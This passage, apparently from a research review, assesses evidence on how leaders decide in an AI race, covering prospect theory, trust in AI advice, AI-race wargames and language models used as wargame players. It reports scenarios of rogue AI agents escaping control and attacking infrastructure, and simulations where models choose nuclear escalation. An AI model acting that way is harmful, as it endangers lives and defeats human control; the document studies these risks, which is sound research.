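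In an AI race, what prospect theory predicts a leader will do depends on his reference point. If he believes his country is behind and sees second place as a sure loss, he may gamble on a crash programme or an attack on the rival's project. Suppose staying behind leaves his country 50 points below its rival, and a crash programme gives it an even chance of drawing level or falling 100 points behind.

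| What the leader treats as normal | Value of staying behind | Value of the gamble | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being level with the rival | −70 | −65 | Gamble |
| The present position, 50 behind | 0 | −20 | Stay behind |

The facts are the same in both rows. A leader who has accepted second place sees the gamble as an even chance of gaining or losing 50, and refuses it because the loss would matter more than the gain. Nobody can observe a leader's reference point directly, and leaders have reasons to misstate theirs in public.

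The preference in the first row is also weak. The loss weight does not affect it, because it multiplies both options, and the leader would refuse the gamble if the chance of losing 100 rose above about 54 per cent. This calculation leaves out the theory's claim that people usually give small probabilities too much weight. A small chance of losing control of AI might therefore deter a leader who would gamble according to the simple version. If he does gamble, that does not confirm the theory, since a leader with no bias could also race if he thought a catastrophe unlikely enough.

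The exponent also implies mild insensitivity to scale, since a loss 1,000 times as large counts only about 440 times as much. In the models of a moratorium, a leader who thought this way would give catastrophe less than half its proper weight, and might race where he would otherwise have paused. This is only an illustration, because researchers estimated these numbers from choices about money, and nobody knows whether they hold for deaths.

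### Trust in advice from AI

Decisions about where to use AI depend partly on how far people trust it. Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its reliability justifies. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that the advice is good.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested both with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds, they judged ten pictures of partly hidden aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst, chosen at random, and was randomly right or wrong. The instructions described the source as either extensively tested or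 still in testing.

The probability of switching after advice from AI was about 20 per cent among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI. It peaked at 25 per cent among those with somewhat more, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this curve, reasoning that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do and that people who know more understand its limits.

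The result is less clear than it seems because the curve counts every switch, and switching is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. Only 25 participants answered both questions about AI correctly, so the fall at the upper end of the curve is based on a small part of the sample. The task is also closer to a radar operator's work than a president's, so the experiment is most useful as evidence about which junior officers will trust an AI adviser in a crisis.

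### Do officials respond like everyone else?

The political scientist Joshua Kertzer collected experiments run on both the public and elites, such as current or former politicians, civil servants and military officers. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, report that he compared 162 treatment effects, each the average change caused by something the researchers varied. After correction for the number of tests, elites and the public differed significantly in only 19 of them (12 per cent).

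Kertzer also argues that elites and the public differ in their political attitudes more because of who the elites are than because of what they know, according to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020). The correlation between elite and public opinion on foreign policy was as low as 0.38 before he adjusted for demographic characteristics, and at least 0.76 in every survey afterward.

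Two groups can appear to respond alike because a treatment affects neither of them. Guntermann and Lenz excluded 23 effects that did not come from real political treatments. Of the remaining 139, only 28 were significant for the public and 30 for elites. When they combined similar treatments and looked only at those that had affected elites, the two groups differed in 19 of 30 cases. That figure probably exaggerates the gap, because selecting treatments with strong effects on elites tends to pick out those that affected elites more than the public.

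Their results are more reassuring about the biases themselves. They had 90 treatments after combining similar ones, and 24 of these tested well-established psychological biases. Subtracting their totals shows that, before correction for multiple tests, elites and the public differed significantly in 5 of those 24 treatments and 27 of the other 66. Expertise seems to offer less protection against a general bias than against other influences, though elite samples are often too small to reveal a difference.

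Military training may make people less likely to follow an AI when it is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the aircraft task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. When the AI was wrong, the cadets followed it about 8 per cent of the time and the public about 18 per cent, after adjustment for other differences. Training may not explain the gap, because the cadets took the test three years later than the public did, and fewer than half of the cadets invited completed it.

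None of these samples consists of heads of state or the chief executives of AI companies, and the way such people gain their positions may select for bias. McDermott cites Stephen Rosen's argument that tyrants are especially overconfident because boldness helped them gain power. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) cites research in which overconfident chief executives were more likely to pursue technological innovation. If overconfident people are more likely to gain these positions, an experiment on ordinary people could understate the overconfidence of those who decide about AI.

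### Do groups correct their members' biases?

Presidents and executives usually consult others, who might notice their errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments on biases that make conflict more likely. The biases included taking risks to avoid losses, assuming that a rival's harmful acts were deliberate, and thinking less of a proposal because a rival made it.

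Groups were about as biased as individuals. Having one member in charge, rather than all being equal, made little difference. Diverse groups did no better than groups of similar people, though their members were slightly more likely to disagree. In Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022), Kertzer said that group deliberation was unlikely to curb the kind of risks Putin seemed ready to take after his invasion went badly.

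McDermott argues that dictators are more exposed to bias because they surround themselves with loyalists and face few institutional constraints. But if discussion alone doesn't reduce bias, honest advisers would help less than she suggests. Constraints could still help if a legislature or a board can stop the leader from acting.

Advisers' views may matter more than how they organise their discussion. Kertzer (2022) and his co-authors assembled records of 2,881 foreign policy discussions between American presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988, and argue that the advisers' attitudes to force influenced what the United States did. Unlike the experiments, these records cover real decisions, but presidents choose their advisers, so it is hard to separate the advisers' influence from the president's own leanings. Presidents also choose who attends meetings. When Jimmy Carter was planning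 to rescue the American hostages in Iran in 1980, he held the decisive meetings when his Secretary of State, Cyrus Vance, who opposed the mission, could not be there.

### Findings that do not replicate

Researchers have failed to reproduce many published findings in psychology, so a list of biases may include some that do not exist. Small samples are one cause. Guntermann and Lenz cite an estimate that the average political science study has a statistical power of 11 per cent, meaning it would detect a real effect about one time in nine.

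Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are true. Studies with 11 per cent power would detect 11 of the true ones. If 5 per cent of the false ones also passed by luck, that would add 45 false positives. Only 11 of the 56 positive findings, or 20 per cent, would then be correct. With 80 per cent power, 64 per cent would be correct.

Each bias has its own experimental record, so the failure of one is little evidence against the rest. A finding deserves more trust if the sample was large and the researchers registered their prediction beforehand, as Horowitz and Kahn did. But the curved relationship they found needs confirmation. In the West Point study by Kahn and colleagues, background in AI did not significantly predict who would follow bad advice, although that study had a smaller sample and tested only for a straight-line relationship.

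### Low stakes in the laboratory

The cadets received 0.1 per cent of the marks for a course for taking part. People might think harder when lives depend on the answer. If they do, experiments would exaggerate leaders' biases.

However, high stakes often bring stress and haste, and McDermott argues that people are least likely to deliberate when they most need to. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes rejected their combat system's correct identification of an Iranian airliner as civilian and shot it down. In 2003 Patriot missile crews trusted their automated tracking system too much, and its errors contributed to three deaths from friendly fire. These cases show that people can trust automation too little or too much even when the stakes are high, but not how common either error is.

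The objection is stronger for decisions that take weeks. A board considering whether to release a model can ask for more tests, but someone with seven seconds to identify an aircraft cannot. The laboratory evidence therefore applies better to a leader responding to an apparent attack than to a company deciding whether to pause.

### Biases that pull in opposite directions

Psychologists have described so many biases that a writer can find one to fit any decision after the fact. A psychologist can blame automation bias if a commander follows bad advice from an AI, and algorithm aversion if he ignores good advice. Insensitivity to scale might lead people to underrate an AI catastrophe, but McDermott also reports that people overrate unfamiliar and dreadful risks. Kahneman thought that optimism offsets the fear of loss. Even a single result can have two explanations, since Plous presented his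 finding about nuclear war as an example of anchoring, in which an initial figure distorts later estimates.

A theory can reasonably include two opposite biases, because the same population can make both errors. It becomes testable when it predicts who will make which error and when. Horowitz and Kahn predicted that trust would rise and then fall with experience, a prediction that could have failed. Horowitz has since suggested that users trust a new technology too much at first, then too little, and finally about the right amount. His example of too little trust is the Union generals in the American Civil War, who preferred muzzle-loading rifles to better ones. But to place a leader in one of these stages, a researcher must know how well the technology works, and experts disagree about that for the most advanced AI.

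Prospect theory has the same weakness when people apply it after a decision. President Trump postponed reviews of AI models on the grounds that the United States was ahead, and a prospect theorist could say that he was protecting a gain. If he had said that the country was behind, the theorist could have explained the same postponement as a gamble to avoid a loss. To test the theory on the next such decision, she would have to write down beforehand what position the president treats as normal and which choice would prove her wrong.

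## What do wargames with human players reveal?

An experiment can isolate one influence on a decision, but it leaves out most of what surrounds a president in a crisis, such as advisers who disagree, a rival who reacts, and news that turns out to be wrong. Wargames restore some of this by having people play the officials or executives. *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, an article about cyberattacks on the systems that control nuclear weapons, argues that even without a large set of past cases, researchers can supply assumptions about the technology and study how people react. The same argument applies to advanced AI. But the assumptions also shape what players do, so anyone using the results has to work out how much of the players' behavior came from the game's design.

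### Teaching, exploring and testing

A teaching game succeeds if the players learn something from it, even if its events are unrealistic. An exploratory game helps researchers find out what might matter in an unfamiliar problem, so they note which options players think of, what information they ask for and where their plans fail. A single run may reveal that none of the players knows who could order a data centre to shut down, though it can't show how often people in real crises would lack that knowledge.

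Researchers use an analytic game to test a claim by running it many times, changing one condition and comparing the players' decisions. War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, describes a wargame called Tantalus in which cyber threats deterred players less than nuclear threats did. If researchers assign the threats to players at random, this kind of comparison can support the conclusion that the type of threat caused the difference.

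Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024), in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, report E. M. Bartels's finer division of games that inform policy into four types. Two are exploratory. System exploration games are used to draw out experts' understanding of a problem, and innovation games are used to find new options. Alternative conditions games are analytic and are used to compare decisions in different circumstances. Evaluation games are used to judge players' actions against a standard.

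A full-scale wargame can last more than a week and take a year to plan, so few people can repeat one. A tabletop exercise simplifies more but takes only hours, so researchers can run it again with other people. Most of the AI games below are short exercises for teaching or exploration. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that writers who call AI destabilising have hardly explored the claim beyond the literature. Short exercises can help make that claim more precise, but they can't establish whether it is true.

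### One game, step by step

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop exercise about a race to build radically transformative AI, meaning AI that would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Shahar Avin, James Fox, Ross Gruetzemacher and others designed it mainly for teaching, but the rules are open enough for players to do things nobody planned.

Each turn of the scenario covers about two years. A "technology tree" shows which advances in AI lead to others, and new abilities bring new problems. In the basic version, two teams play the American and Chinese governments, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent.

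Every turn, each team chooses two policy actions and divides its research effort among projects. The actions can be almost anything, from recruiting scientists to blockading Taiwan, but with only two, teams have to neglect something. Teams choose without knowing what the others have chosen, and they can keep a move secret from everyone except the facilitator. For example, the Chinese team might publicly offer a safety treaty while secretly sending hackers to steal Alphabet's research.

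The facilitator then decides what happens, a step called adjudication. Each team has a budget and scores for soft, hard and cyber power. These help determine whether an action succeeds, often together with a dice roll. Much still depends on the facilitator's judgement, because no rulebook could cover every action. A team that finishes building a radically transformative AI typically rolls again to see whether the system is safe.

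Facilitators talk with the players after a game, and the designers encourage facilitators to record the main events on a form. Facilitators completed the form for only 17 of the 43 games that Gruetzemacher and colleagues analyse.

### What happened in 43 games

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher ran those games between September 2020 and July 2024, and later identified twelve groups of recurring patterns. When research was public, the companies almost always raced each other, and they urged governments to take safety seriously while often neglecting it themselves. Theft of AI models and research secrets was among the most common events. In about a third of the more recent games, China invaded Taiwan to seize its chip factories. Disruptions to the chip supply tended to slow AI progress without stopping it.

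Players rarely agreed to slow down or to build advanced AI jointly, and when they did, at least one party usually cheated. Yet good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate, and players who paused development early often avoided a catastrophe.

No team delayed deploying its radically transformative AI because of imminent safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. The approaching end of the game may explain this better than ignorance does, since many players worked in AI or its governance and knew about the danger. A team that waits on the last turn gains nothing, whereas a real company can release its product later. OpenAI did pause training in 2026 after safety incidents, but stopping for a few weeks sacrifices much less than giving up the lead in a race that is nearly over.

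In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked to stop the other from developing AGI. Burdette and Demelash reasoned that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. The games are only weak evidence against this claim, because a team that is about to lose has little reason to hold back when its players won't have to live through the resulting war.

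Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. The facilitators helped design the game, ran it, supplied the observations and wrote the paper. They also exchanged lessons as they went, so their three accounts are not independent. The players tended to be young, educated and affluent people from Europe and North America, and many were more comfortable playing Western leaders than Chinese ones. The paper reports most patterns with words such as "often" rather than counts.

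Running the game also changed the facilitators' views. They came to worry more about a war over AI, and to find a Chinese victory in the AI race more acceptable if Western states kept their autonomy. This suggests the game can change minds, including those of the people who wrote its rules, but their change of view is not independent evidence that the new views are right.

### RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises

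RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI reports having run hundreds of "Day After AGI" games on a platform called Infinite Potential. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise that requires no preparation from players. Typically, 10 to 16 people play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. A facilitator playing the National Security Advisor leads them through a crisis set 12 to 18 months in the future, and they recommend what the president should do. In the second turn the crisis changes, usually for the worse, and at the end the players look back at their first recommendations.

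RAND's game has no rival team. RAND writes the scenario beforehand, so the players' advice does not determine what happens in the second turn, and they hardly face the consequences of their decisions. The game is closer to a structured discussion than to Intelligence Rising.

RAND ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times in 2025. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. Players' preferred response depended on whom they suspected. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they needed China's help to stop it from spreading. They could not easily act against China and seek its help at the same time. In the second turn, players learned that uncontrolled AI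 agents had carried out the attack. Some then argued that civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared this would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis.

Beliefs that players could not check were just as important in the six runs described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In the scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then an American company claims to have built it. Players who thought the first country to have AGI would gain an advantage favoured more aggressive measures. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. This fits the theory that the risk of conflict depends on what leaders believe about AGI. But RAND did not assign these beliefs at random, so a hawkish outlook could explain both players'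 beliefs and their advice.

*Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter's account of another RAND report, describes six wargame sessions in which a Chinese AI system begins repairing the security flaws that had given American agencies access to Chinese networks. Many players wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before losing it, although they had little reliable intelligence about what the system could do.

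Other exercises exposed gaps in planning. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten games in which 119 participants faced a pandemic caused by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Participants most wanted better biological surveillance and early warning. According to RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, players without an agreed threshold for a national crisis spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it.

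Two RAND reports, *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios*, each combine observations from 26 games. Both include a scenario called Business and Civil Society, and their dates overlap, so adding the totals might count some games twice. In the economic games, players almost always warned that AGI could displace workers faster than retraining programmes or unemployment systems could cope. They also found no easy way to adopt AI quickly enough to keep up with China without risking more unrest at home.

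RAND has also built games about relations between states. *Insights from the Development and Play of Tsunami* (2025) describes one in which players act as national leaders bringing AGI into their societies amid economic, military and cultural problems. *Exploring Instability Risks in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026) introduces Breakwater, a game for studying when either country might use cyberattacks or military force to slow the other's progress, how beliefs about the speed of AI development affect the risks players take, and what makes the rivalry more or less stable. Theorists of preventive war have tried to answer largely the same questions by reasoning alone. So far RAND offers only initial observations and hypotheses from early plays.

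### The Societal Warfare games

RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven two-hour games held between June 2025 and April 2026. The players, who included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND researchers, again acted as members of the Principals Committee. In the scenario, China first runs an information campaign that exploits Americans' grievances about AI safety and jobs lost to AI, then physically attacks AI infrastructure.

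Players struggled to distinguish between protest, foreign influence, hacking and physical attack, which made it hard to decide who was responsible in time to respond. State and local officials might face such a campaign first, without clear communication with federal agencies or much understanding of the systems involved. Players also thought the United States lacked good arrangements for identifying an attacker and responding jointly with its allies, and that ordinary diplomatic, economic and cyber measures might not be enough.

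These findings are useful as a list of problems to investigate. A former official who doesn't know whom to call in a state government has probably noticed a real gap, and researchers can check it against laws and emergency plans. RAND also reports that players thought hostile propaganda succeeded because its audience already distrusted the government and AI companies. The players may be right, but the game did not test their opinion because no members of the public took part.

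### What players reveal and what designers put in

A game can surprise its designers only in the parts they left undecided. The table lists five results from Intelligence Rising and the RAND exercises, and separates what players contributed to each from what the designers had already decided.

| Result | What players contributed | What designers supplied |
|---|---|---|
| American policy was less consistent than Chinese policy (Intelligence Rising) | How they portrayed each new president | An election every two turns for the US team |
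| Governments fell behind companies (Intelligence Rising) | Familiar regulations, adopted late | Fast progress, with problems that pile up unless governments act early |
| China could nationalise companies more easily (Intelligence Rising) | Close cooperation between the two Chinese teams | Extra checks when the US team tried to nationalise |
| The best response depended on who was responsible (Robot Insurgency) | Incompatible plans for different suspects | An attack with no known culprit |
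| Existing tools might be inadequate (Societal Warfare) | The particular gaps they noticed | A campaign that escalates to physical attacks |

The first three results would probably be weaker under other rules. If the Chinese team had to roll dice for a leadership struggle every two turns, China might look less steady. Players might also cheat on agreements more often if the facilitator asked each party in secret whether it would comply or defect, because the question would remind them that they could cheat and give them a chance to do so.

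Players' unprompted behaviour is more informative. For example, the Chinese government and company teams often spent most of the game at the same table, although the facilitator had presented them as separate. Even this may mainly show what British and American players believe about China.

Players' omissions can also be informative. In Intelligence Rising, players rarely prioritized auditing AI companies, and teams that had not secured their research were often shocked to lose it late in the game. The rules allowed them to act earlier, but they had only two actions a turn, so every precaution took the place of something else they could have done.

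Requests for information need more careful interpretation. Smith and colleagues set out to learn, among other things, which capabilities and plans players wished they had, and their notetakers also record needs that the discussion only implies. An exercise run this way will nearly always produce a list of things the government lacks, so the length of the list is poor evidence of how unprepared the government is. The list can still show what players miss most.

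### How little seven games show about frequency

RAND does not say how many of the seven Societal Warfare games had each outcome. If players failed to identify the attacker in time in five of them, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval for the failure rate in games of this kind would run from 29 to 96 per cent. Even if they failed in all seven, the interval would run from 59 to 100 per cent.

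An event that never happened in the seven games could still be common. If it has probability p in each game, the chance of seven games without it is

(1 − p)^7.

This is 2.5 per cent when p is about 0.41, so the interval runs from zero to 41 per cent. Estimating a frequency near one half to within 10 percentage points either way would take about 96 games.

If all 43 games of Intelligence Rising had offered a chance to delay deployment and nobody had taken it, the upper limit on the rate of delay would be about 8 per cent. The much greater apparent precision would apply only to how often such players would delay under those rules, not to how much their choices would differ from a real chief executive's. The calculation also assumes that the games were independent, although the same three people ran them.

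Counting people instead of games would exaggerate the evidence. The exercises that Shenk and colleagues describe had 119 participants in ten groups. Participants influenced others in their group, so for decisions that the groups discussed, there are closer to ten independent observations than 119.

### Players who are not leaders, and mistakes that cost nothing

The four Robot Insurgency groups had 50 players in all. Seven were current or former senior officials, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts. In one run, nine of the 12 players were junior analysts.

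How much it matters that players aren't senior officials depends on the finding. Kertzer's comparisons give some reason to expect ordinary people and elites to share general biases. Findings about players' knowledge of government are less likely to carry over, since a cabinet secretary might know who can order a company to shut down its systems even if a law student doesn't.

Players in a wargame don't suffer real consequences for their mistakes, so they can try bold options that they would reject in office. War on the Rocks warns that games also give players a strong bias towards action. A president who is unsure may wait for more intelligence, but someone who has given up two hours for a crisis exercise will probably want to do something. Both effects could have made the players in the cyber exercise more willing to sabotage the Chinese system. On the other hand, players don't feel the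 fear or face the public anger that might push a real president to act.

The scenarios also assume the failure that researchers want to understand. In Robot Insurgency, AI agents have escaped no matter what the players advise, so the exercise can help show how officials might respond to a loss of control, but not whether they would have prevented it or how likely it is. Rich Girven of RAND says the goal is preparedness, not prediction, which is a sensible answer to this objection. He also calls the exercises a growing empirical base for understanding how people reason about AGI, but they can become one only if researchers compare how people respond to different situations, including some in which nothing has gone badly wrong.

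### Designs that would tell us more

Smith and colleagues suggest that future runs of Robot Insurgency might let players identify the attacker quickly. RAND could test whether this affects escalation by randomly assigning groups to play with or without that ability. It would need to write down beforehand what counts as escalation and keep everything else the same.

Suppose that five of seven groups without the ability recommended a military response, compared with two of seven groups with it. If the ability had no effect, a difference at least this large, in either direction, would still arise by chance about 29 per cent of the time. With the same proportions in 70 games, that figure would fall below 0.1 per cent. Running 70 games of two hours each would be a lot of work, but RAND says it has already run hundreds. Some researchers hope to get more runs by using language models as players,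 but the models may not decide as people do.

Some groups should also face a false alarm, such as an ordinary criminal attack that looks like the work of a rogue AI. If they recommend the same drastic measures, the players in the original version may have been reacting to being in a crisis game rather than to evidence about AI. Players should be able to wait without seeming to have failed, and shouldn't know which turn is the last. Asking each player for a private recommendation before the discussion would show whether the group changed anyone's mind.

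People other than a game's writers should help referee it and interpret the results. In some wargames a separate group, called a white cell, makes the rulings. Two white cells could judge the same moves without consulting each other, and their disagreements would show how much an outcome depends on the referee. Gruetzemacher and colleagues want other teams to develop their own games, and would like to compare results from other parts of the world. Such comparisons would be especially valuable for claims about China, which now rest largely on Westerners' ideas of how Chinese leaders behave.

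Researchers will probably never persuade a large sample of serving leaders to play. They could still run a few games with recent senior officials and many with other people, using the same rules and scenario. If the two kinds of group asked different questions or chose different options, researchers could not safely draw conclusions about leaders from the larger sample. Breakwater would be a good game for this comparison. Researchers could randomly assign each group to play the country that was ahead in the AI race or the one that was behind, and the groups' decisions would help test whether the country ahead is more likely to attack.

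## Can language models stand in for human decision-makers?

Properly testing one change to a wargame could take 70 sessions with human players. Language models, the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT, can play hundreds of games in hours, according to War on the Rocks. If models chose as people do, researchers could use them to study crises over advanced AI in far more games than serving officials would ever have time to play. So far, models' choices have been too unlike people's, and too sensitive to wording, for models to replace human players.

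### Why researchers use models as players

Besides saving time, language models give researchers more control over experiments. Human groups differ in their members, mood and facilitator, so it is hard to tell what made one group more aggressive than another. With a model, a researcher can change one sentence of the instructions and keep everything else the same.

Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, told 20 models to imagine leading a country and to rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. The question described five things as low or high: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Each model rated all 32 combinations ten times in each of two versions of the question. That made 640 questions per model, more than any head of state would agree to answer. In the basic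 version, the chance of success had the largest effect of the five for 17 of the 20 models.

Researchers can also vary a game's structure. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) uses models to study conditions that are important in theories of international relations, such as the number of powers and whether they can communicate. It also analyses what the models write privately before they move. Its main aim is not to show that models behave like human leaders.

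### Stated reasons and real causes

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) collected about 780,000 words of models' reasoning from simulated nuclear crises, roughly three times the length of the recorded deliberations of President Kennedy's advisers during the Cuban Missile Crisis. This reasoning may not show why the models acted as they did, because earlier research that Chupilkin cites found that a model's explanation can leave out the detail that changed its answer.

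Payne had each model write an assessment, then a forecast, and only then choose a move, so that the assessment couldn't be an after-the-fact excuse. The assessment still may not cause the move, because the same training could incline a model toward both bold assessments and bold moves. In some games, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 accurately described its worsening position but kept choosing restraint.

A direct test would replace the assessment with one that has the opposite conclusion and check whether the move changes. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a weaker but useful test. They had models write a discussion among team members before choosing for the team, and varied the discussion's length. Longer discussions led to more aggressive choices, so the text affected the choice, but its length may have mattered more than its arguments.

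People also give reasons that weren't the causes of what they did. This is less of a problem in a design like Chupilkin's, which tests what matters by changing the facts and comparing the answers, without asking for an explanation.

### Payne's nuclear crises

Payne set GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash against one another. Each pair played six games and each model played one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two fictional states resemble the superpowers of about 1960. One has better technology and more nuclear weapons, and the other has a bigger army.

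Each turn, a model reflected on the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from what it had announced. Both sides moved at once, choosing from 30 options that ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the rival's capital and cities. Payne scored the options from −95 to 1,000 but showed the models only descriptions. At nuclear levels, an accident sometimes replaced the chosen action with a more extreme one, and only the side that had the accident knew it was accidental.

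In every game, at least one side engaged in nuclear signalling, such as putting weapons on alert. Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76 per cent. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two cases were accidents that pushed GPT-5.2 beyond what it had chosen. No model used any of the eight options that involved a concession.

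The 95 per cent figure for tactical nuclear use seems to count every option that Payne scored at 450 or more. Two of those options, at 850 and 950, are threats or preparations for a strike, so the share of games in which a nuclear weapon was detonated in combat could be lower.

The table gives Payne's results for each model. The percentages are shares of its 14 appearances, counting both sides of its game against itself.

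| Model | Reached 450 (tactical use) | Reached 850 (strategic threat) | Reached 1,000 (strategic war) | Average forecast error, in points | Average underestimate of the rival, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% | 85 | −6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% | 149 | −55 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% | 97 | 43 |

GPT-5.2's behaviour changed most between scenarios. Without a deadline, it reached the tactical level in 17 per cent of its games and lost all four games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. Payne concedes that he can't fully separate the effects of the deadlines from those of the scenarios that contained them. The models were told in one of these scenarios that whoever struck first would probably survive, and in another that defeat would destroy their regime.

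The last two columns measure misperception. GPT-5.2 tended to predict more restraint than its opponents showed, while Gemini predicted more aggression. Some errors hurt the model that made them. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won.

These averages depend heavily on the scores that Payne gave to the options. GPT-5.2's average error was 97 points, which is the gap between a formal diplomatic protest and all-out conventional war. Two neighbouring nuclear options, scored 575 and 725, are 150 points apart. A model that mistook a protest for all-out conventional war would therefore have a smaller error than one that confused those two nuclear options. Measuring error in steps on the ladder instead of points might rank the models differently.

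Payne sees support in these games for Jervis's work on misperception and for classic theories of nuclear bargaining. But the models' training text very probably included those theories. When a model reasons about credibility as the strategist Thomas Schelling did, it may be reproducing his arguments, in which case the game gives no independent evidence that he was right about people. Payne's game also had no human players, so nobody knows whether people would have escalated less than the models.

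### How closely do models match people?

Lamparth and colleagues recruited 214 national security experts, formed them into 48 teams and had them play a game in which they advised the US president during a crisis near the Taiwan Strait. A US aircraft carrier and its escorts face a swarm of Chinese militia boats, and the team must decide when the ships may fire and how far to use a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second move, the weapon has misfired and caused Chinese casualties, and China either escalates or tries to keep things as they are. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, models from 2024 or earlier, played the same game separately, each writing the parts of all six members of a team.

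For 16 of the 21 possible actions, the difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose the action was not statistically significant. The same was true of ten actions for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o. Even sizable differences could fall short of significance. By a rough calculation, if half of the 48 expert teams chose an action, a model would have to choose it about 18 percentage points more or less often in 80 simulated games for the difference to be significant. The newer models also matched the experts on fewer actions than GPT-3.5 did, so we can't assume that more capable models will choose more like people.

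The models and the experts often differed over violence. Telling GPT-3.5 the president's priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made it more likely to fire on the Chinese vessels. All three models were more likely than the experts to increase arms production after the misfire. The simulated discussions also had what Lamparth and colleagues call a "farcical harmony", in which members made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the instructions stressed that they had to reach agreement through discussion.

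Changing the players' age, sex or profession made no significant difference to what the models chose. Neither did describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist, or every member as an aggressive sociopath. This is the most damaging result for anyone who wants to simulate a particular leader. If a simulation gives the same answer for pacifists and sociopaths, we can't use it to learn how Donald Trump and Xi Jinping would differ.

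Those models are old now, but a newer comparison is not much more encouraging. *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT 5.2 and Gemini 3, with groups of students at American universities. The four simulations covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54 per cent of the time in the first round and 16 to 33 per cent in the second. Each choice had three to six options, so picking at random would have matched the students 17 to 33 per cent of the time.

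The fall may be partly an artefact, because the students heard and discussed the results of the first round before choosing again, while the models, going by the printed prompt, had to answer for both rounds in a single reply. Also, only one group of students played each country or organisation, so we don't know how often two groups of people would have agreed with each other, which is the standard a stand-in has to meet.

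### Are these data about people at all?

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, argue that wargames played by language models provide data about the models, not about people. They see a wargame as a way to study human judgement under pressure. Players bring professional habits, tacit knowledge and attitudes to risk that they might never mention in an interview, and the discussion afterwards reveals some of these. Panda and Reddie call it a category error to treat a wargame as a search for the best strategy, which a machine could carry out instead.

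The reply in War on the Rocks accepts that games with only AI players reveal much more about the models than about how humans would fight, and the results from Lamparth and colleagues support this conclusion. The reply's only objection is that machine decisions are also a proper subject for wargames.

But the argument doesn't rule out models standing in for people. An insurer's table of death rates doesn't resemble a person, yet it predicts how long groups of people will live. Researchers can test whether a model's choices track human choices closely enough to be useful, even if the model reaches them differently.

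### Why do models escalate?

Panda and Reddie blame the training text, because strategists have written much more about threats, resolve and the use of nuclear weapons than about how to calm a war down or end one after a limited nuclear strike. A model trained on this literature will have many more examples of escalation than of de-escalation to draw on.

The reply suggests that the objectives the game assigns are the cause. In a small test it describes, AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states, Red and Blue, with a long-standing border dispute. When the players set their own aims, they staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. After Red received tactical nuclear weapons, they avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Then Red received an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

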